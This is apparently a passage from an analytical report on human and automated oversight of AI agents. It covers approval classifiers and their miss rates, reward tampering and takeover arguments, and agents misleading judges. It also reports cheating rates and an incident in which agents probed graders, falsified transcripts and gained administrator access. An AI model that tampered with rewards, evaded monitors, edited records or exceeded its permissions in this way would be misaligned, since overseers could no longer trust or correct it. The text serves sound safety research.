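A model can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to people. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that comments on proposed changes to software. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it does not measure how many faults the model missed.

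The developers accepted that the reviewer would miss more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people ignore a reviewer that raises too many. They calculated the value of a comment as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a real fault wastes an hour, a check takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50 per cent chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 20 per cent chance loses a minute.

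If a fault would waste 100 hours, a comment about it is worth making even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. A board concerned with catastrophic failure should therefore accept many more false alarms than a software team would, at least while its members keep reading them.

Trębacz and colleagues warned against using the same model to grade work in training and to review work for people. A training grader can be oversensitive and can use extra information about the task, while a reviewer has to earn people's trust on ambiguous work. They also warned that teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee. Programmers acted on 46 per cent of the reviewer's comments on code written by OpenAI's own agent, compared with 53 per cent for human-written code. That may mean the reviewer is slightly worse at judging work by the same underlying model, although the two sets of code could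 differ in other ways.

### Automated approval of agents' actions

Anthropic now uses a two-stage classifier in place of user approval. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower stage reasons about what the filter flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, the second stage reduced mistaken blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

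Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test, because an agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record it. With so few, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

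OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would take the agent outside a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would once have required a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After those rejections, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Because ordinary use contains few dangerous actions, the company tested safety mainly on artificial ones, and the reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of those in which the agent was overeager.

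Independent tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests, and most of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope got through. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to test the reviewers in three products, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

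| Test | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues, with the rules stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

The results differ so much largely because the tasks differ. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but does not mention that it may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

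A more capable reviewing model could not reliably infer these rules. OpenAI's product approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual reviewing model and 82 with a stronger one. When the researchers added the rules to the request, all three products improved greatly. A board may gain more by stating what an agent is allowed to do than by using a more capable reviewing model.

The remaining errors show two further weaknesses. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, so a reviewer can't tell who owns the job unless it also reads the results of the agent's earlier searches. In a common test with nine models, giving the reviewer those results as well as the rules reduced misses from 9 to 2 per cent. Anthropic withholds search results from its reviewer because they may contain planted instructions that could mislead it. OpenAI's reviewer sometimes recognised that an action lacked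 authorisation but approved it anyway, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible.

Anthropic compared manual approval with classifier approval in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the classifier sessions. Users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If an agent attempts one irreversible and harmful action a week, a reviewer that misses 10 per cent of them will let through about five a year.

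Stating the rules also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues ran 384 complete tasks with the rules included, no agent proposed a forbidden action, so the reviewers had none to catch. But the researchers took the rules from the test's answer key. A board would have to write its own and could leave out an important one.

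## What the agent gains by influencing the board

Board members look at a screen and press a key, software counts the votes, and a computer adds the result to the agent's reward. Reward tampering can happen at any of these steps.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes several forms of such tampering. The agent may change the program that computes the reward, for example by rewriting the video service's formula so that every session earns 220 points. It could also falsify the data, for example by logging a ten-minute session as three hours. When the program is trained on people's feedback, the agent can influence that feedback, and this form concerns a board most. Researchers often call the direct seizure of a reward signal "wireheading", a name that recalls a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner stimulated the pleasure centres of rats' brains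 through electrodes.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its reward even if people had never given it a wrong reward.

Their example assumes away the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so either could explain them. The agent can test this by holding paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, so the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees and concentrates on that.

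With a board, the members' real satisfaction corresponds to the box, and their recorded vote to the camera. An approval forged in the database gives the agent the same reward as one it earned by satisfying the members.

People could try to teach the agent that such rewards don't count, perhaps by pressing a button whenever something blocks the camera. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that this may fail because the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. That conclusion fits the new evidence as well as the intended lesson does.

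The danger comes from what the agent does next to protect its reward. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers pointed out that it could always make its reward slightly more secure by protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for every available source of energy. Like Byrnes, Cohen expected a far-sighted agent to behave well until people could no longer switch it off, so a board could learn little about it from a clean record.

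In the interview, Cohen set out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay a small price now for information it can use later.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation people intended.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. Some course of action would give it enough power to secure its reward.
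6. It can defeat people who try to stop it.

The third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than an explanation that involves a planet, a computer and people who read its output. But an agent that works with computers and committees already has to understand them, so the longer explanation takes little extra effort. This is probably true of an agent supervised by a board. The last two assumptions are the most demanding. Without them, the agent might still tamper with its reward, but people could stop it.

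Adding AI overseers would not necessarily help. Cohen argued that if the overseers also sought reward, a more advanced agent could offer to secure their reward along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

One objection is that training may not produce an agent that wants reward. The podcast's hosts took this partly from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a breeder always breeds from the dog in each litter that performs a trick best, then after many generations the dogs may be excellent at the trick without knowing that anyone was selecting them. Reward may likewise shape an agent that has no concept of reward.

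Cohen replied that to succeed at unfamiliar tasks, an agent has to treat something it observes as evidence about its goal. This might be the score in a new video game, or a user telling an assistant that its work is perfect. The agent can then interfere with the observation. Cohen also thought it unlikely that a system would become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it.

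Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, since it selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and selects only on what has actually happened. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm can test an agent on imagined situations.

His reply about unfamiliar tasks is strongest for agents that keep learning what people want while they work, and weaker for agents that do one narrow job and stopped learning before release.

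An agent that seeks reward has a motive to seize the board's signal. An agent that doesn't seek reward lacks that motive, but it also has no reason to fear losing a vote. The panel in *Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* works only if the AGI cares about the signal, so its designers have to accept that the AGI will also have a motive to seize it.

Training can also produce tampering in an agent that doesn't seek reward. If the agent happens to find a trick that fools the evaluator, the resulting reward makes the agent more likely to repeat it, much as reward reinforced the boat's circling in the lagoon.

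### When seizing the signal pays

Suppose an agent does seek the panel's signal. Good conduct earns +1 with probability *a* and −1 otherwise, an average of 2*a* − 1. Trying to seize the signal earns +1 with probability *q* and −1 otherwise, an average of 2*q* − 1. The agent therefore does better on average by trying to seize the signal whenever *q* is greater than *a*.

An unreliable panel therefore gives the agent less reason to behave well. The 20-member panel rewarded good conduct only 74 per cent of the time, so an agent with a 75 per cent chance of seizing the reward signal would try to seize it. If the panel rewarded good conduct 98 per cent of the time, the same agent would behave well.

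The result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. The simple version assumes that the agent keeps earning −1. In practice, people would probably switch it off. If being off counts as 0, trying to seize the signal is worth *q* per period over the long run.

| Chance that good conduct earns the reward | Chance of success that makes seizing worthwhile if failure means −1 from then on | The same if failure means being switched off |
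|---|---|---|
| 74% | over 74% | over 48% |
| 90% | over 90% | over 80% |
| 98% | over 98% | over 96% |

Switching off an agent that has attacked its overseers is still sensible, but the prospect of shutdown is a weaker deterrent than in the simple version of the argument, especially when the panel is unreliable.

The chance of success may also rise over time, as the agent learns more about the panel and its computers.

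Under the panel proposal, members could meet in person, perhaps in pairs, and be interrogated to check that nobody had compromised them. This might expose a member who had taken a bribe, but it would be less likely to expose one whom the agent had convinced, since that person would have nothing to hide.

### Misleading the people who judge

An agent can control a board's verdict by breaking into a computer or by changing what the members see or believe.

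In 2017 research by Christiano and colleagues, people compared short clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to the judges to be holding the ball. The agent didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because people preferred the clips that looked like grasping and training reinforced the behaviour that produced them. Once someone noticed the problem, adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved it.

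Language models have more ways to seem right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and gave people three to ten minutes to judge their answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on questions about long texts and 18 per cent on programming problems. Those models are now old, and a board could spend longer on each case. But newer models produce work that is harder to check, so extra time may not restore the judges' accuracy.

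A majority vote magnifies the effect of the agent's influence on individual members. If the agent's presentation cut each member's chance of recognising a harmful session from 80 to 40 per cent, the share of such sessions caught by a board of seven independent members would fall from 97 to 29 per cent.

Current systems can also persuade people very effectively when that is their task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A board should therefore not count on its members' experience in argument to protect them, even though they know they should be sceptical and approving an agent's work is different from donating money.

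### How often current agents cheat

Cheating on a task is related to seizing the signal but milder, and it is easier to measure. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

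| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The definition covers more than tampering with a scorer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

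The wide range shows that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But even at the lowest rate, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating a day, if the model cheated as often in real work as in the tests. The tests also miss any cheating that Gray Swan's methods don't detect.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for detecting the cheating. When the UK government's AI Security Institute questioned models that had tried to cheat, they did not always admit it, and in fewer than half of cases did they call it wrong. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent. Gray Swan used different tasks,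 so comparing its figures with these does not show whether newer models cheat less.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied even a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The habit also carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

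A board's rejections may teach other agents a trick they would not have found on their own. The board could keep rejected work out of the agents' shared records, but the agents would then also lose warnings about honest mistakes.

### Agents that investigated their grader

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was largely an attempt to influence a grader. OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit flaws in software, and each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages on an improvised board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR. The main motive of those that joined the attack seemed to be learning how the grader worked.

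Agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts, the grading process or the software they were supposed to attack. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made some entries display a different command from the one they had run. All the falsification Wijk and colleagues saw was small in scale. Even so, a board that relied on those transcripts would have been reviewing a record that the agents could edit.

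OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the grader never checked how an agent obtained the flag. The agents kept going for days without improving their scores.

On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. They had moved from guessing how the evaluator worked to reading and altering parts of it.

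Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In the earlier calculation, *a* is zero for an impossible task, so cheating is the better option if it has any chance of success.

A board could change this by letting an agent report that it is stuck. If the report earned 0, a pass +1 and a failure −1, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of cheating successfully would do better to report. But the agent would also abandon honest attempts with less than a 50 per cent chance of success, so a board that wants hard problems solved has to give the report a lower score.

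OpenAI also found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The incident fits both sides of the dispute about reward, because agents reasoned explicitly about how to pass the grader, but some of their methods may have been habits that training strengthened.

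It shows that agents can tamper with records and evaluators well before they have a realistic chance of escaping human control. It does not confirm Cohen's full argument, because his patient planner would have avoided anything that might get it switched off, whereas these agents were easy to detect by the end and gained nothing.

People had earlier chances to stop it. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not understand its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, agents had built another board.

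### Giving the agent a short horizon

Seizing a signal usually takes preparation, so an agent that cares only about the near future has less reason to do it. Suppose the preparation takes *k* weeks, during which the agent earns −1 a week, after which the seizure always succeeds. If the panel rewards good conduct a fraction *a* of the time, an agent that cares about the next *N* weeks does better by seizing the signal only if *N* is greater than *k*/(1 − *a*). With 26 weeks of preparation, *N* must exceed 100 weeks if the panel rewards good conduct 74 per cent of the time, and 1,300 weeks, or 25 years, if it does so 98 per cent of the time.

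If the agent can prepare secretly while it collects its normal reward, any horizon longer than 26 weeks is enough, however reliable the panel is. The designers would then have to choose a horizon shorter than the fastest possible takeover, and they can only guess how long that would take. Cohen added that an agent that cares only about the next hour might still gain by disabling the clock that ends the hour, if it could do so before anyone noticed.

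His own proposal, boxed myopic AI, adds a physical barrier. The agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room for one episode. The agent can act only by displaying text, and the operator gives the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximize only the rewards it gets before then, though it can still learn from earlier episodes. The setup is meant to make the fifth assumption false, because nothing the agent does in the room can bring it power outside before its rewards end.

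The agent could still earn reward by flattering the operator or making false answers sound plausible. Cohen considered this bad but not disastrous, because the agent would have no reason to make the operator do anything after the operator left. But the operator might take a persuasive false idea into the outside world. A second person could watch for signs of manipulation and end the episode, though this would help only if that person resisted the same arguments.

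Because the episode ends when the operator leaves the room, the agent has an incentive to keep the operator there. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is "yes", giving it sends the operator out and ends the agent's rewards, so the agent does better by answering "no". The design is also unsuitable for the video service, because an agent in a sealed room cannot choose videos for 280 million sessions a week. It suits questions whose answers people can study before they act on them.

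In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a less restrictive version, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They trained agents to consider only the reward for the current step, but added an overseer's estimate of how useful that step would be later. Later success does not reinforce an earlier step, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would raise its reward later.

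In one test, an agent in a simple grid earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw one go in. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box and push in more. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. In another test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. The model trained with MONA avoided this and wrote better programs.

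At the video service, ordinary training credits the first alarming health video with the three hours of viewing that follow. Under MONA, that video would get credit only for its immediate results and for the overseer's judgment of where it was likely to lead. This would protect the service if the overseer recognised the pattern. It would not stop a trick that earns its reward in one step, such as a falsified log entry. It would also prevent the agent from discovering a good long-term strategy if the overseer didn't see its value.

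### An agent that is unsure what people want

Another approach gives the agent an incentive to favour oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that aims to serve a person but is uncertain what the person prefers. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the video service's agent has a new type of recommendation that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A board that always decides correctly would block the new type only if it were harmful, so asking the board first is worth 8 on average, and the agent benefits from the board's power to stop it.

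The benefit shrinks if the board makes mistakes. When the board is wrong with probability *e* in either direction, asking is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only if the board is right more than two-thirds of the time. The benefit also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it were 99 per cent sure that the new type was good, the board would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time for asking to be worthwhile. A wrongly confident agent will therefore ignore the board when correction would be most useful.

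The model also assumes that the agent cares about what people really want and treats the board's decision as evidence of it. Cohen's reward-seeker cares about the recorded decision instead, so it would benefit from forging one. The off-switch game shows why an agent with the right kind of uncertainty about what people want would accept control, but it does not explain how to train such an agent.

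### Charging the agent for interference

An agent that is certain of its goal may interfere with a board even if the goal is benevolent. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that tries to increase the total welfare of a population and sees no value in being corrected. It would not want to kill everyone, since that would defeat its goal, but it might still want to control the few people who can overrule it.

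Under Clark's assumptions, how much the agent loses by harming its overseers depends on how many there are. Seven board members are less than a billionth of the world's eight billion people, so harming only them barely lowers the agent's total. If the agent expected control of the board to recover 1 per cent of what it could achieve, at least 1 per cent of the population, or 80 million people, would have to hold the veto to deter it. These numbers depend on a convention that sets the goal's maximum value equal to the population's total welfare, and Clark acknowledges that this convention is not based on evidence. Clark's argument is also no longer persuasive if the agent values being corrected, as in the off-switch game.

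Designers could instead give the agent a separate penalty *c* for overriding people, however few. In the simple calculation, the agent would then gain from seizing the signal only if *q* were greater than *a* + *c*/2. If the panel rewarded good conduct 74 per cent of the time, a penalty above 0.52 would deter even an agent that was certain to succeed.

A penalty deters the agent only if the agent still counts it after seizing the reward signal. If the penalty arrives through the same channel as the reward, an agent that controls the channel can delete it. The agent would have to count the penalty while choosing a plan. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a related principle called current-RF optimisation. The agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function (RF), so it gains nothing from a plan to install one that gives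 higher rewards.

An agent that judges everything by its present reward function may also resist a legitimate revision by the board, because the revised function would lead it to do things that the present one scores badly. Designers can try to make the agent ignore possible revisions when it plans. Judging by the present function also does not stop the agent from falsifying the information that the function receives, unless the function detects this.

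Defining interference may be harder than deciding how heavily to penalize it. Cutting the board's connection clearly counts, but an agent can also sway a vote by choosing which true facts to mention. If the penalty applies to every influence on the members, the agent cannot explain its work to them, but if it applies only to force and forgery, persuasion goes unpenalized. A practical rule might penalize any private contact with members and any change to the board's records, and let the agent submit one explanation that everybody can see. The members would need to compare that explanation with a separate record that the agent cannot edit.
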